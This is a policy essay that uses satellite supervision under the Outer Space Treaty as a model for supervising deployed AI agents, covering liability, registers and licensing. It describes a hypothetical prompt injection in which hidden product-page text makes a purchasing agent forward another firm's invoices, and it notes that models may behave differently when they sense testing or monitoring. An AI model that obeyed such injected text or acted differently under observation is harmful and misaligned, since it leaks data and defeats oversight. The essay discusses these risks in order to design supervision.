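# Continuing supervision of deployed AI agents: what it would take in practice, judged by how states supervise satellites

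## The treaty duty of continuing supervision and why AI agents raise the same problem

The Outer Space Treaty is the founding agreement of international space law. It opened for signature in January 1967, came into force that October, and had 118 member states by October 2025. Most of it concerns governments, which may not put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim the Moon, and must pay for damage their space objects cause. Article VI extends the treaty to private companies. A state must answer for what its companies do in space, give them permission beforehand, and keep overseeing them afterwards. The treaty calls this last duty "continuing supervision" but does not specify what it involves.

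National regulators have spent decades working out how to supervise satellites after launch. Much the same problem now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, such as software, accounts or payments, with little human input at each step. A government or a company can examine an agent before release, but the agent then works for months in conditions that nobody examined. Satellite regulation is useful here only as a source of methods, some of which worked. Space law does not apply to AI agents, and Article VI does not require states to supervise them. The treaty has come up in debates about AI before, but for other reasons. Quartz reported that Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, proposed it as a model of how Cold War rivals could agree on a short text limited to common ground.

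### Where the clause came from

Article VI opens with a general rule that states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out, and must ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. The next sentence covers companies, whose activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". The final sentence covers international organisations.

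The wording grew out of a dispute over whether companies should be in space at all. The Soviet Union's draft declaration of principles, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962), would have had all space activities "carried out solely and exclusively by States". The United States wanted to allow private enterprise, although few entrepreneurs were waiting to take part. *The Origins of Authorisation* (von der Dunk, 2011) notes that the first American venture into commercial satellites, the Comsat Corporation, was a government-driven monopoly, and that only a handful of states could realistically reach space at the time.

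Soviet negotiators gave up the states-only rule in 1963. Kolosov (1997), in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, a Russian account of the talks, lists it among three Soviet proposals missing from the declaration the UN General Assembly adopted that December. In return, the Soviet side obtained the principle that a state would always be responsible for anyone active in space. Von der Dunk sums up the bargain as "private activity but public responsibility". Masson-Zwaan (2023), in *Widening the horizons of outer space law*, also dates the compromise to the negotiation of the 1963 declaration, three years before the treaty talks.

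The clause was already old text by 1966. Dembling and Arons (1967), two NASA lawyers who followed the talks closely, record in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* that Article VI came almost word for word from the Soviet draft and that the American draft contained nothing comparable. The American delegate asked for one change, "nongovernmental entities" in place of "nongovernmental bodies corporate". The Soviet delegate accepted it, and debate on the sentence about supervision ended there. The delegates were more concerned with other issues. Masson-Zwaan describes a Soviet demand for equal access to satellite-tracking facilities on other countries' soil, without which Moscow was not prepared to take the treaty further. Neither account gives any sign that anyone asked what a supervising state would have to do from day to day.

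During the negotiations, the Soviet delegation argued that states should report on their space activities only voluntarily. According to Dembling and Arons, this left the treaty's article on reporting ambiguous. So although a state must supervise its companies, it has no clear duty to show anyone else how it does so.

### What the four key phrases leave open

The treaty does not define "national activities", the term that determines which companies a state answers for. Von der Dunk finds three readings among lawyers. Some take "national" to refer to nationality, so that a state answers for its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. Others hold responsible any state that launched the satellite, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. This reading is a problem when a company buys a satellite already in orbit, because the company's home state had no part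 in the launch and so would bear no responsibility for what the company does with the satellite. A third group holds that a state answers for the activities it has jurisdiction to control, because people conduct them from its territory, because its nationals conduct them, or because the satellite is on its register. Later UN texts on the Moon and on satellite broadcasting also tie responsibility to jurisdiction, which favours the third reading. Under that reading, two or three states may be responsible for one satellite. Eight years later, *Scoping National Space Law* (von der Dunk, 2019) still described the article as giving no guidance on which private activities need a national licence.

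Lawyers also disagree about how much responsibility the treaty places on states. Ordinarily, a state is responsible for private conduct only if it failed to take due care. Von der Dunk reads Article VI as removing that limit, so that a company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's own. Most space lawyers agree, following an interpretation by the jurist Bin Cheng. Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, objects that a treaty of basic principles is an odd place to depart so far from general law, particularly when the negotiators barely discussed doing so. The disagreement matters for supervision because a state that is responsible for a company's breach, however careful the state was, has good reason to find out early what the company is doing.

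The treaty places the duty to authorise and supervise on "the appropriate State". The 1963 declaration used "the State concerned", which referred back fairly clearly to a responsible state. The treaty's phrase is singular, and nobody explained how to pick one state out of several. Proposals have included the launching state, the state most closely involved, and the state from whose territory the operator mainly works. Von der Dunk argues that several states may be responsible, but that at least one of them must run a licensing and supervision system. In practice, every state that has legislated has treated itself as appropriate.

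Their laws differ, however, in whom they cover. In *Authorization of Space Activities*, a set of three short commentaries on the clause by Aoki, Jah and Hobe, Aoki notes that most states cover both activities from their own territory and those of their nationals abroad, while some cover only one or the other. A company's state of nationality is responsible for its wrongful acts even when that state's licensing law does not cover the company. A state can also remain liable for damage after losing control. When a foreign operator takes over a satellite after launch, the state whose territory was used for the launch may have no further legal control over the operator, yet it stays liable for damage indefinitely. Von der Dunk suggests that such a state insist on being the one to register the satellite, since registration gives it continuing jurisdiction.

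"Authorization" is the least obscure of the four phrases. Hobe equates it with a licence and counts about 25 countries whose space laws set requirements for one. Dembling and Arons conceded in 1967 that both "authorization" and "continuing supervision" were open to different interpretations, but thought that Article VI implied at least "a certain minimum of licensing and enforced adherence to government-imposed regulations". Their example was Comsat, a company outside government that federal agencies authorised and regulated under statute. (American lawyers still dispute whether the article binds companies directly, without a national statute.)

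Jah, who works on tracking space objects, reads "continuing supervision" strictly, as "oversight and critical watching" that no activity may go without. Jah writes that no government can meet that standard, and that the growing number of satellites makes the problem worse. Governments do quite well at authorising activities but fall short on supervising them. Jah proposes joining the two duties, so that a company must hand over the data needed for supervision to be authorised.

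This is a demanding interpretation, and Jah presents it as a personal one. Dembling and Arons take a more modest view, in which a state meets its treaty duty by licensing its companies and enforcing the rules, which a competent regulator could manage. The text supports either reading, but it does not allow a regulator to issue a licence and then stop supervising, because "continuing" would mean nothing. Within those limits, each state has had to decide for itself how closely to supervise, with some help since 2013 from the General Assembly's recommendations on national space law.

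### Why a check before release does not settle the matter for an agent

Suppose a firm of forty people gives an AI agent the job of buying its office and cleaning supplies. The agent is a language model connected to the firm's stock list, an email account, several suppliers' websites and a payment card with a monthly limit. When printer paper runs low, it compares prices, writes to a supplier about delivery dates, places the order, pays and files the invoice. Someone in the office looks at the monthly total, but nobody approves each step, because the firm uses the agent to avoid having to do so. Two parties are involved: the developer, which trained the model, and the operator, in this case the firm itself, which put the agent to work and controls its permissions.

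Suppose the developer and the firm both tested the agent carefully before its first day. Six months later, the developer has replaced the model with a newer version. The office manager, pleased with the results, has raised the card limit and connected the agent to the accounts system. The agent keeps notes on past orders, and these now influence what it buys. A dishonest seller has added text to a product page, invisible to human visitors, that instructs purchasing agents to order there, and language models sometimes follow instructions in material they were only supposed to read. The original tests covered none of this. Even if nothing had changed, they would not have been conclusive, because tests sample a limited number of situations and an agent in daily use will eventually meet one that the testers left out.

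Satellite regulators face the same problem, though it develops more slowly. Before launch, they examine a plan covering the intended orbit, the fuel reserve and how the satellite will be brought down at the end. Five years later, a thruster may have failed, the fuel may be lower than planned, and other companies may have filled the neighbouring orbits, but the licence still describes the satellite as planned. A supervisor, meaning the public authority that oversees an activity after it has begun, has to find out the current situation and needs some power to act on what it finds. Both requirements also apply to supervising the purchasing agent. A bad order of printer paper does little damage, but the same kind of system can also handle payroll or maintain a hospital's software.

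### How satellites and agents differ

| | Satellites | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands, most of them on a national register | Unknown; one firm can run hundreds, and no general register exists |
| Speed | Operators can usually predict orbits days ahead | Many actions a minute, often complete before anyone looks |
| Copying | Each new one needs a factory and a rocket | A new copy can start in seconds |
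| Visibility to outsiders | Radar and telescopes can follow it without the operator's help | Outsiders see an order or an email, often with no sign that an agent produced it |
| Bottleneck | Launch | None as tight; large developers and cloud companies come closest |
| Change after release | Hardware stays as built; software and orbit can change | Model, instructions, tools and permissions can all change within a day |
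| Response to being watched | None of its own, though its operator may time a manoeuvre to avoid observers | Behaviour can differ when the input contains signs of a test or of monitoring |

Most of the differences in the table make agents harder to supervise than satellites, and the lack of a bottleneck probably matters most. Every satellite has to be launched, and a launch is expensive, conspicuous and easy for a government to hold up. Jah's proposal to refuse authorisation to companies that withhold data depends on having a point at which a government can refuse. A firm that wants a purchasing agent doesn't have to pass through one. It can rent a model from a large developer, which will then know something about how the model is used, or it can download a model whose weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work) are public and run it on its own machines.

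The number of agents, their speed and the ease of copying them widen the gap. A regulator with a modest staff can read the file on each satellite it licenses, but nobody could do that for agents, if only because a firm may start fifty and delete them within hours. Human staff also can't read every action as it happens, so any close supervision of agents will have to rely on software for at least the first review.

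A less obvious problem is that the best evidence of what an AI agent did is in the records of the companies being supervised. A satellite operator that misreports its satellite's position risks being caught by others who track it with radar. Tracking reveals little about a satellite's purpose, but it gives a supervisor one source of facts that the operator does not control. An agent's recorded behaviour may also be atypical. Some models pick up cues that they are being tested and act differently, so good conduct under observation is weaker evidence about an agent than a steady orbit is about a satellite.

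The two cases also differ in timing. The drafters of Article VI wrote their rule before a private space industry existed, and companies developed under it. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that, unlike rockets in the 1960s, algorithms are already everywhere and businesses increasingly use them to automate their operations. A duty to supervise AI agents would have to apply to firms that already depend on them.

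Other large differences make agents easier to supervise than satellites. Because an agent is software, its operator can keep an action log, a time-stamped record of its inputs, tool calls, approvals and results, at little cost. When a satellite stops transmitting, engineers may have to guess at the cause from the last signals it sent. With a full log, an investigator can trace an agent's bad purchase to the web page that prompted it, and can often rerun the same situation on a copy of the agent without risking real money.

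An operator can also pause an agent between two steps and restart it the next day, whereas a satellite in low orbit keeps moving at more than seven kilometres a second whether or not anyone controls it. Pausing an agent can cause trouble if it leaves a payment or data transfer half-finished, but this is usually less serious than a dead satellite in a crowded orbit.

AI agents are also easier to repair than satellites. Nobody is likely to visit a small satellite to replace a failed thruster, whereas a developer can correct a fault in a model and send the new version to every customer of its online service within hours. An update can spread a new fault just as quickly, however, and it does not change copies that customers have already downloaded. Developers and operators also control the logs, the pause control and the updates. A public supervisor can use these only where the law, or a condition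 of a permission, requires those companies to keep the records and follow its instructions.

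## Deciding which agents are covered and who answers for them

A supervisor has to know which activities it is responsible for before it can oversee them. American space regulators have struggled with this for years. Congress gave the Department of Transportation authority over commercial launch and re-entry, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) exercises. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) assigns radio frequencies, and the Department of Commerce licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) lists newer activities that fit none of these categories, including satellite servicing, private space stations, debris removal and fuel depots.

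A company that wants to refuel other people's satellites needs a launch licence to reach orbit and a frequency to communicate with its craft. But no agency is clearly responsible for deciding whether the craft may approach another satellite, or for monitoring the approach.

### The American gap and the 2026 pilot

Attempts to close the gap go back to 2015, when Congress told the Obama administration to propose a system. The administration proposed giving the job to the Department of Transportation. Republicans in Congress disagreed, and a bill to give it to the Department of Commerce nearly passed in 2018. The Biden administration sent its own proposal in 2023, as a House committee was about to take up a different bill, and the effort stalled again.

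Meanwhile the FAA has covered part of the gap through its payload review, a check on a rocket's cargo before launch. By statute it can stop a launch that would jeopardise US foreign policy interests, among other things. *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* (Montgomery 2018) shows that the agency has used this power unevenly. In 1999 it withheld approval from a nuclear-powered space tug because it could find no agency that would supervise the tug in orbit. In 2004 it approved a model habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the question of supervision. Ten years later it encouraged Bigelow's plan for a lunar habitat but did not approve it. In 2016 it approved a lunar lander from Moon Express, reasoning that it could enforce what the company had stated in its application and that this would count as continuing supervision, which would limit supervision to what the applicant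 had promised.

The current attempt comes from the Office of Space Commerce, part of the Department of Commerce, which is acting on a presidential order of August 2025 without new legislation. The law firm Pillsbury describes the office's March 2026 proposal as an alternative approval, with set timelines, that each existing regulator could choose to accept in place of its own requirements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "presumption of approval". In July the office's *All Systems Go* announced that a call for interest would follow within weeks. The call came out in August, with replies due by 5 October.

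The Office of Space Commerce's *Call For Interest* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot. A selected company fills in one application, which the office reviews with the FAA, the FCC, NASA and the Departments of War and State. The office works through any objections with the company and issues a certificate, which may come with recommended practices. During the pilot the certificate has "no direct legal effect", and the company still needs its FAA and FCC licences. The office hopes a certificate will eventually satisfy some of the FCC's debris rules and replace parts of the payload review. According to the office's *Space Commerce Certification* page, it chose four participants in November 2026 and published a draft application form for comment.

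Opinion on the scheme is divided. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that it may add to the uncertainty it is meant to remove. Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, told a July hearing that he still had to assess whether legislation was needed. More important for this report, the call describes every step up to the grant of a certificate but none after it. The pilot may give companies a quicker answer before launch, but it leaves open who will supervise the refuelling craft in flight.

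### Does Article VI bind a company without a statute?

The FAA's payload decisions depend on a disputed point of American law, which is whether Article VI takes effect without an act of Congress. Some treaties take effect in the United States on ratification, but others, which lawyers call non-self-executing, need legislation first. Montgomery argues that Article VI is non-self-executing because its wording refers to future action and leaves policy choices to a legislature. The chief American negotiator's testimony supports the same conclusion. On this view, until Congress legislates for a particular activity, companies may carry it on without authorisation or supervision, and the FAA may not use the treaty to block their launches. The argument concerns only domestic law, not what the United States owes other countries.

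Montgomery takes up that second question in Ground Based Space Matters' *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies*, and concludes that the United States meets its obligations anyway. On this view each state may decide what form authorisation takes, how often supervision happens and which activities need either, so no government has to spend money supervising someone playing the harp in orbit. Some American agencies inspect every year, some every day, and some only after an accident. Montgomery also notes that a 2015 statute subjects space mining to "authorization and continuing supervision by the Federal Government" but gives no agency the task.

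Michael Listner, a space lawyer writing in SpaceNews, argues the opposite. He reads the word "shall" in Article VI as creating a mandatory duty, and notes that the Constitution gives a ratified treaty the same force as a federal statute. On this account, private space activity is a privilege, like driving on public roads, which the government may grant, supervise and withdraw. Listner adds that the United States has carried out the duty through launch legislation since 1984, and that three decades of licensing, a practice other states have followed, have fixed the article's meaning.

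Suppose the refuelling company applies to launch before Congress has passed a law on refuelling. If Montgomery is right, the FAA cannot refuse just because nobody regulates refuelling. The craft then flies unsupervised, and the United States still has to answer to other governments for what the craft does. If Listner is right, the government must supervise the craft, but the company has no office to apply to, and no agency has the inspectors or penalties to do so. Listner's evidence from practice comes mainly from launches, which a statute already covers, so it is weakest for the activities in dispute.

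Montgomery's position has weak points too. The FAA can reply that it is applying a statute, because Congress told it to protect foreign policy interests and a breach of treaty could damage them. The harp example also supports too broad a conclusion. Article VI refers to the activities of non-governmental entities without exception, and a state free to exempt any one of them could exempt them all. The example better supports supervising trivial activities lightly.

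Listner has the better case on what a state owes under the treaty, and Montgomery on what an agency may do to a company without a statute. If both are right, the state can break its duty while the company breaks no rule. An AI treaty or statute addressed only to governments would risk the same result. To avoid it, the law has to specify which private party owes the duty and which authority can enforce it.

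The law also needs a default for activities that nobody foresaw. Congress licensed space activities one kind at a time and then could not agree on the next. If a government left agents to its existing regulators, with medical agents under the health regulator and trading agents under the financial one, an agent that handles office purchasing would probably have no regulator. It would be safer to cover every agent that fits a general description, make one authority responsible for those no other regulator covers, and let that authority exempt agents whose activities are too trivial to need supervision.

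### Who answers when the purchasing agent does harm

Suppose a dishonest seller hides an instruction on a product page to confirm each order by forwarding recent invoices from other suppliers. The office purchasing agent reads the page and follows the instruction. One invoice is from a local stationer and shows its bank details and the layout of its bills. Within a week, somebody has sent convincing fake bills to the stationer's customers, and two have paid. The stationer learns only that the invoice was sent from the firm's email address.

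The seller is the real wrongdoer but may be abroad under a false name, so the stationer will look for someone closer to hold responsible. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into parts that help to distinguish the candidates. The model does the planning. The harness is software that turns the model's output into actions, returns the results to the model, and can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold, a further layer, gives the model access to tools such as email.

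In this case the developer trained a model that followed instructions in text it should only have read. The maker of the agent software, often a different company, built a harness that sent attachments to an unfamiliar address without anyone's approval. The firm, as operator, gave the agent access to the accounts system where the invoices were. The office manager, the user, asked for cheap paper. The manager seems to have done nothing wrong as a user, but also decided, on the firm's behalf, to connect the accounts system.

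Claimants have begun to take each of the three companies to court. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the same year an American court allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns the developer's own safeguards. The paper leaves open whether whoever deploys an agent should be liable even without fault, and warns that firms may stop using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure that risk.

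A supervisor needs to know on the first day whom to call, and the operator is the best choice, even if courts later divide the blame among several parties. Every deployment has an operator, but a firm that has downloaded a public model may have no continuing relationship with its developer. The operator also controls the agent's permissions, can switch it off, and is usually the only party the victim can name. The long dispute over "the appropriate State" in Article VI shows the problem with leaving the choice open.

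A forty-person firm would answer only for what it controls, namely what the agent may reach, what records it keeps and who can stop it. It would not have to inspect the language model, which a firm that size cannot do. The supervisor would then go to the developer about the model and to the software maker about the missing approval step, since each would have its own duty. If the firm only subscribes to a finished purchasing service and cannot change the permissions, the company that runs the service is in substance the operator and should answer first.

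### Why agents are hard to count

All this assumes that the stationer, or an investigator, can connect the email to the firm. Here the email included the firm's address, but often there will be no such clue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that lawyers have underestimated how hard it is to trace an agent's actions to someone. In its example, a user asks a home assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a second company's model, and sends out cheap agents that run on a third company's model. Three months later, investigators find that the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

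The paper gives six reasons why counting agents is hard, and most of them already apply to the office purchasing agent. The agent may start several copies of itself to compare suppliers, and it is unclear whether they are one agent or several. Some copies may run on another company's model, so counting by model gives a different answer. The copies may finish within minutes. Successive updates may leave nothing of the original agent. A copy can take over all or part of the agent's memory, and then it is not obvious which is the original. Finally, nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, and two agents that behave alike may have different goals.

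Arbel and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an agent risks liability for it, and so has a reason to make its actions hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity a legal system might want. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity identifies the agents themselves as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise them directly. The case for thick identity is that humans cannot watch every step of the work they delegate to an agent. If a shop worker commits a crime for private reasons, the law punishes the worker and does not rely on the employer alone. But penalising the wrong agent would deter nothing, just as a twin has no reason to behave if the other twin always takes the blame.

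To get both kinds, the paper proposes an "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The agents in charge would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with agents whose goals matched theirs. Badly organised entities would lose their assets and disappear. On this argument, each surviving entity would eventually behave as one coherent agent, without anyone having to count the agents inside it.

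That last step is a prediction about how markets in AI-run companies would develop, and no such market exists to test it. The proposal would also normally limit the owners' liability to what they had put in. If the firm had placed its purchasing agent in an entity holding a few hundred dollars, the stationer might recover very little. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already reach the owners of companies with too little capital, and that legislators could extend liability if experience showed a need. A public supervisor doesn't have to settle the matter, because it issues its orders to people and companies. For that it needs thin identity, which it can establish without deciding whether this morning's copies were one agent or five.

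### Narrowing authority when an agent creates another

Thin identity fails if actions can't be traced past the first sub-agent to the operator. *How to Count AIs* proposes a technical remedy that doesn't require algorithmic corporations. The agent at the top holds a secret cryptographic key. When it creates a sub-agent, it issues a token, a signed digital pass that specifies what the sub-agent may do and for how long. One sub-agent may read network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the signature before acting on a request and refuses anything the token doesn't permit. An investigator can later trace the signatures from the sub-agent to the key, and the key to its owner. Business software already uses passes of this kind to give employees different levels of access.

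A legal duty could turn this practice into a few firm rules. An agent should not be able to pass on a power that it lacks or that its operator has told it not to delegate. A sub-agent's permission should end no later than its parent's, and cancelling the parent's should cancel every permission beneath it. Sub-agents should also draw on one shared balance, because their separate limits can add up to more than the parent has left to spend. If the purchasing agent has $1,000 left for the month and creates seventeen sub-agents with a limit of $100 each, no single limit exceeds the balance, but together they permit $1,700 of spending.

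Narrow permissions alone would not have stopped the leak of the stationer's invoice. Suppose a sub-agent with no access to email reads the seller's page and copies the hidden instruction into its report. The parent agent, which does have access to email, may then follow the instruction. Tokens limit what each agent can do directly, but they don't stop it from passing on instructions that another agent may carry out. An operator therefore has to treat a sub-agent's report with as much suspicion as the web page it draws on.

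The chain is harder to maintain between companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation's control, agents that share a platform with agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The operator has less control in each successive case. If the purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent to arrange delivery, the purchasing firm cannot inspect or cancel what the freight agent then creates. Each operator should answer for its own side, and both should record the request when it passes between them. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and that a system let it in, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorised it. Someone outside the two companies has to hold that information, which is the main argument for a public register.

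### What a register of agents should list

States already keep a register of this sort for space objects. The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to enter each object in a national register and to send the United Nations five items: the launching state or states, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit, and the object's general function. States must send these "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline. Later updates are mostly optional, but states should report, as far as feasible, when an object has left orbit. The five items do not include the operator's name. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which keeps the central register, has reported in recent years that a little under nine in ten spacecraft are registered.

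This is a respectable figure for a register that relies on governments to file their own entries. It can be calculated only because independent tracking shows what is in orbit. A register of agents could be missing half its entries without anyone knowing, so its designers should prefer entries that other people have a reason to check.

They also have to decide what counts as one entry.

| Unit of registration | What the purchasing firm would file | Advantage | Weakness |
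|---|---|---|---|
| Every instance | An entry for each copy and sub-agent | Full detail, in principle | Most entries are out of date within minutes |
| Every deployment | One entry for the purchasing agent, amended when its model, tools or limits change | Shows what the agent may do | Frequent amendments; operators can split or merge deployments |
| Every operator above a threshold | One entry for the firm, once its agents' combined powers pass a set level | Gives the supervisor a lasting contact | Little detail on any one agent, and no entry below the threshold |

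Registering every instance is the closest equivalent to registering satellites, but it would be the least workable option. If the purchasing agent started twenty sub-agents each working day, one small firm would produce about 5,000 entries a year. A hundred thousand such firms would produce 500 million, nearly all for agents that no longer exist. The details of each instance belong in the operator's action log, where an investigator can look them up after an incident.

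Three tests help in choosing between registering operators and registering deployments. An entry should still be accurate some weeks after filing. It should lead to a person or company that will still exist after the agent has gone. And someone should be able to refuse to deal with an agent that has no entry. Registering operators does better on the first two tests, but registering deployments gives the supervisor more information about the risk. A sensible combination is to register operators above a threshold and have them list separately only the deployments that could do serious harm.

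The threshold should depend on what the agents can do rather than on the size of the firm or the model. The most useful measures are how much an operator's agents together can spend or promise without a person's approval, whether they can reach other people's money or private data, and whether a mistake could injure someone or interrupt an essential service. Harm that the operator cannot undo should count for more. The purchasing agent starts well below the threshold because it can do little harm beyond ordering too much paper, but it may cross it once the office manager connects it to the accounts system. Operators should have to check whether they have crossed the threshold whenever they widen an agent's permissions.

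The third test, refusal, depends on the people an agent deals with. Arbel and colleagues doubt that businesses would check agents' credentials voluntarily. Some customers prefer anonymity, some sellers would rather not know, agents can present false credentials, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check. They propose requiring agents that take significant actions to present registered credentials, and requiring businesses to verify them. A business that failed to do so would be jointly liable. They also describe a lighter version for fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, which is the better place to begin because banks and hospitals already have to check whom they deal with. Neither version would catch an agent that someone runs privately on a downloaded model if it never deals with a business that checks.

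Registers also create paperwork, which burdens small users most. A large company can give it to its lawyers, while a shop with one useful agent may decide to give up the agent. A badly drafted rule could leave automation to the firms that least need help with it. The threshold would avoid much of this problem, because most small users would file nothing. They would still answer for harm, and their agents' messages and payments would carry a reference that the software maker could match to a customer for an investigator with legal authority to ask. A merchant who accepts a card payment relies on a similar arrangement with the bank.

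For small firms above the line, the company hosting the agent could fill in most of the entry from the account settings and leave the firm to confirm it. The Office of Space Commerce allows about thirty minutes for an expression of interest in its pilot, and a basic entry for an operator should take no longer. An exemption based on headcount would excuse a three-person company whose agent runs the payroll for two hundred others, though it would be simpler to administer.

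## Setting the conditions on which an agent may operate

A register identifies whom the supervisor should contact, but it does not set out what the agent may do. Without an agreed limit, neither the operator nor the supervisor can tell when the agent has gone too far. Space regulators set limits by attaching conditions to an operator's licence. An operator that breaks a condition can face a penalty or lose the licence.

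### What the General Assembly recommended

The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration and use* (resolution 68/74, 2013) is the closest thing to an agreed outline of a national space law. Its eight recommendations are for states to consider "as appropriate". According to the preamble, they are not an authoritative interpretation of the space treaties, so a state does not break Article VI merely by departing from them.

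Two of the eight concern coverage. A national law may cover launch and return, the running of launch and re-entry sites, and the control of objects in orbit. A state may add other matters, such as spacecraft manufacture or research. The law should also apply to the state's citizens and companies abroad. But the state should consider holding back where another state already exercises jurisdiction, so that operators do not have to meet the same requirements twice.

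Under the third and fourth recommendations, a competent authority should authorise space activities, and the law should clearly set out how that authority grants, changes, suspends and revokes permission. Conditions should help keep activities safe, limit the risk to people, property and the environment, and prevent harmful interference with other operators. They may also reflect national security, require the applicant to show experience and technical skill, and include technical standards, in particular the UN's guidelines on space debris.

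The resolution covers routine supervision in one sentence, in its fifth recommendation. States should ensure it through, for example, "a system of on-site inspections or a more general reporting requirement", and enforce it with suspension, revocation or penalties. An inspector in a control room can find things that an operator left out of its reports, whereas a supervisor that only receives reports depends on the operator's candour. The resolution treats either arrangement as adequate and does not specify how often an inspector should visit or what a report should contain.

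Under the last three recommendations, each state should keep a national register and may ask operators to report changes, especially when a satellite stops working. It can look for ways to recover from an operator any compensation it has to pay other countries, and it can require insurance. Supervision should continue if a satellite changes hands in orbit, so the state should require either permission for the transfer or a report of it from the operator.

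A law on AI agents could adopt nearly all of this list with small changes of wording. But the gap in the fifth recommendation would remain, and a state that copied all eight might still not know what to ask an operator for each month.

### Similar licences with different conditions

The resolution was based on existing practice. Takeuchi, who works at the Japanese space agency, explains in *Implications of State Authorization and Continuous Supervision for Contemporary Space Activities* (2020) that a UN working group collected member states' laws and extracted the essentials. Takeuchi then compares the laws of Japan, the United States and France with the resolution. All three countries use licences, with written procedures and penalties, and the laws are broadly similar in coverage.

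States agree much less on what a licensee has to do. Japan's review standards call for efforts to remove a satellite from low orbit within 25 years of the end of its control. They also cover hazards that the UN debris guidelines omit, such as contamination of the Earth by material from other celestial bodies. The US government's 2019 standard practices, which its regulators draw on, set more numerical standards. The risk that a re-entering craft injures or kills someone should be below 1 in 10,000, and disposal should have at least a 90% chance of success, with a goal of 99%. An operator has to calculate these probabilities and defend its calculations, whereas a sensible plan can satisfy a duty to make efforts.

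Takeuchi warns that such differences may lead to "license shopping", in which operators move to the country with the easiest terms. This is plausible, but the paper names no company that has moved, and some of its evidence weakens the argument. Both governments went further than the UN guidelines required, although stricter rules could have cost them business. Takeuchi suggests that they were responding to a consensus among their own space companies and agencies, or to concern about debris.

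Operators of AI agents could choose which country's conditions apply to them far more easily than satellite companies can. A satellite company that moves has to take its engineers and control room with it, whereas the forty-person firm could switch to a purchasing agent hosted abroad in an afternoon. One remedy, suggested by the General Assembly's second recommendation, is to attach the conditions to the firm wherever its agent runs. The European Union's AI Act goes further by also covering systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the company behind them is elsewhere.

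### Britain's tailored licences

A company that wants to control a satellite from Britain applies for a licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, the country's spaceflight regulator. Under the regulator's *Guidance for Space Operations licence applicants and licensees* (2026), the company answers more than 140 technical questions. It has to apply at least six months before it needs the licence, or twelve if the mission is novel or complex.

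The main safety test is whether the applicant has made the risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The applicant may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time or difficulty involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The regulator does not consider whether the applicant can afford the measure. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Spaceflight Regulatory Objectives* (2026) adds that officials decide case by case, and warns applicants not to treat its objectives as a checklist that guarantees a licence.

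The licence that follows is specific to the mission. The regulator must give written reasons for each condition, and it publishes a model licence with sample reasons. The licensee must operate as described in its application. It needs the regulator's agreement before it moves the satellite from the accepted orbital location or lets anyone else operate it. It must also keep technical and commercial records, hold insurance and maintain an end-of-life plan.

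Each licence has a reporting plan that lists what the company must send and when. The model plan starts with confirmation that the antenna and solar panels have opened, followed by yearly health checks and regular financial statements. The regulator can change the plan while the licence is running if it tells the company first, so it can start asking about a new hazard without reopening the whole licence.

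A recent change to satellite licensing shows how a regulator can relax its control over an operator and still be kept informed. Some older licences contain conditions about which ground stations the company may use to command its satellite. Under licences issued after 27 July 2026, the company only has to notify the regulator before using a new station, and can go ahead unless the regulator raises a concern. The company still needs the regulator's agreement to move the satellite. The operator of an AI agent could likewise notify the supervisor of minor changes and ask permission only for those that could do serious harm.

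Under the British system, the regulator learns about each mission in detail and sets licence conditions that fit it. But applicants wait months and cannot be sure what the licence will contain, and officials spend a lot of time on each application.

### Presumed approval in the United States

The FCC uses its frequency licences to impose rules on debris as well. On 22 July 2026 it adopted a new rulebook, Part 100, to replace Part 25. *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the order containing the new rules, sets up a "licensing assembly line" that will "default to yes".

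The applicant fills in standard forms made up largely of certifications, which are signed statements that it meets a rule. The FCC accepts these without checking them first. If the applicant can make all of them, the FCC presumes that approval is in the public interest. For example, an applicant can certify that its satellites for low orbit measure at least 10 centimetres in their smallest dimension, which counts as big enough to track. If they are smaller, it has to explain how others will track them. An applicant that breaks a rule outright, for example by not planning to dispose of satellites orbiting at 500 kilometres through re-entry, has to request a waiver and justify it.

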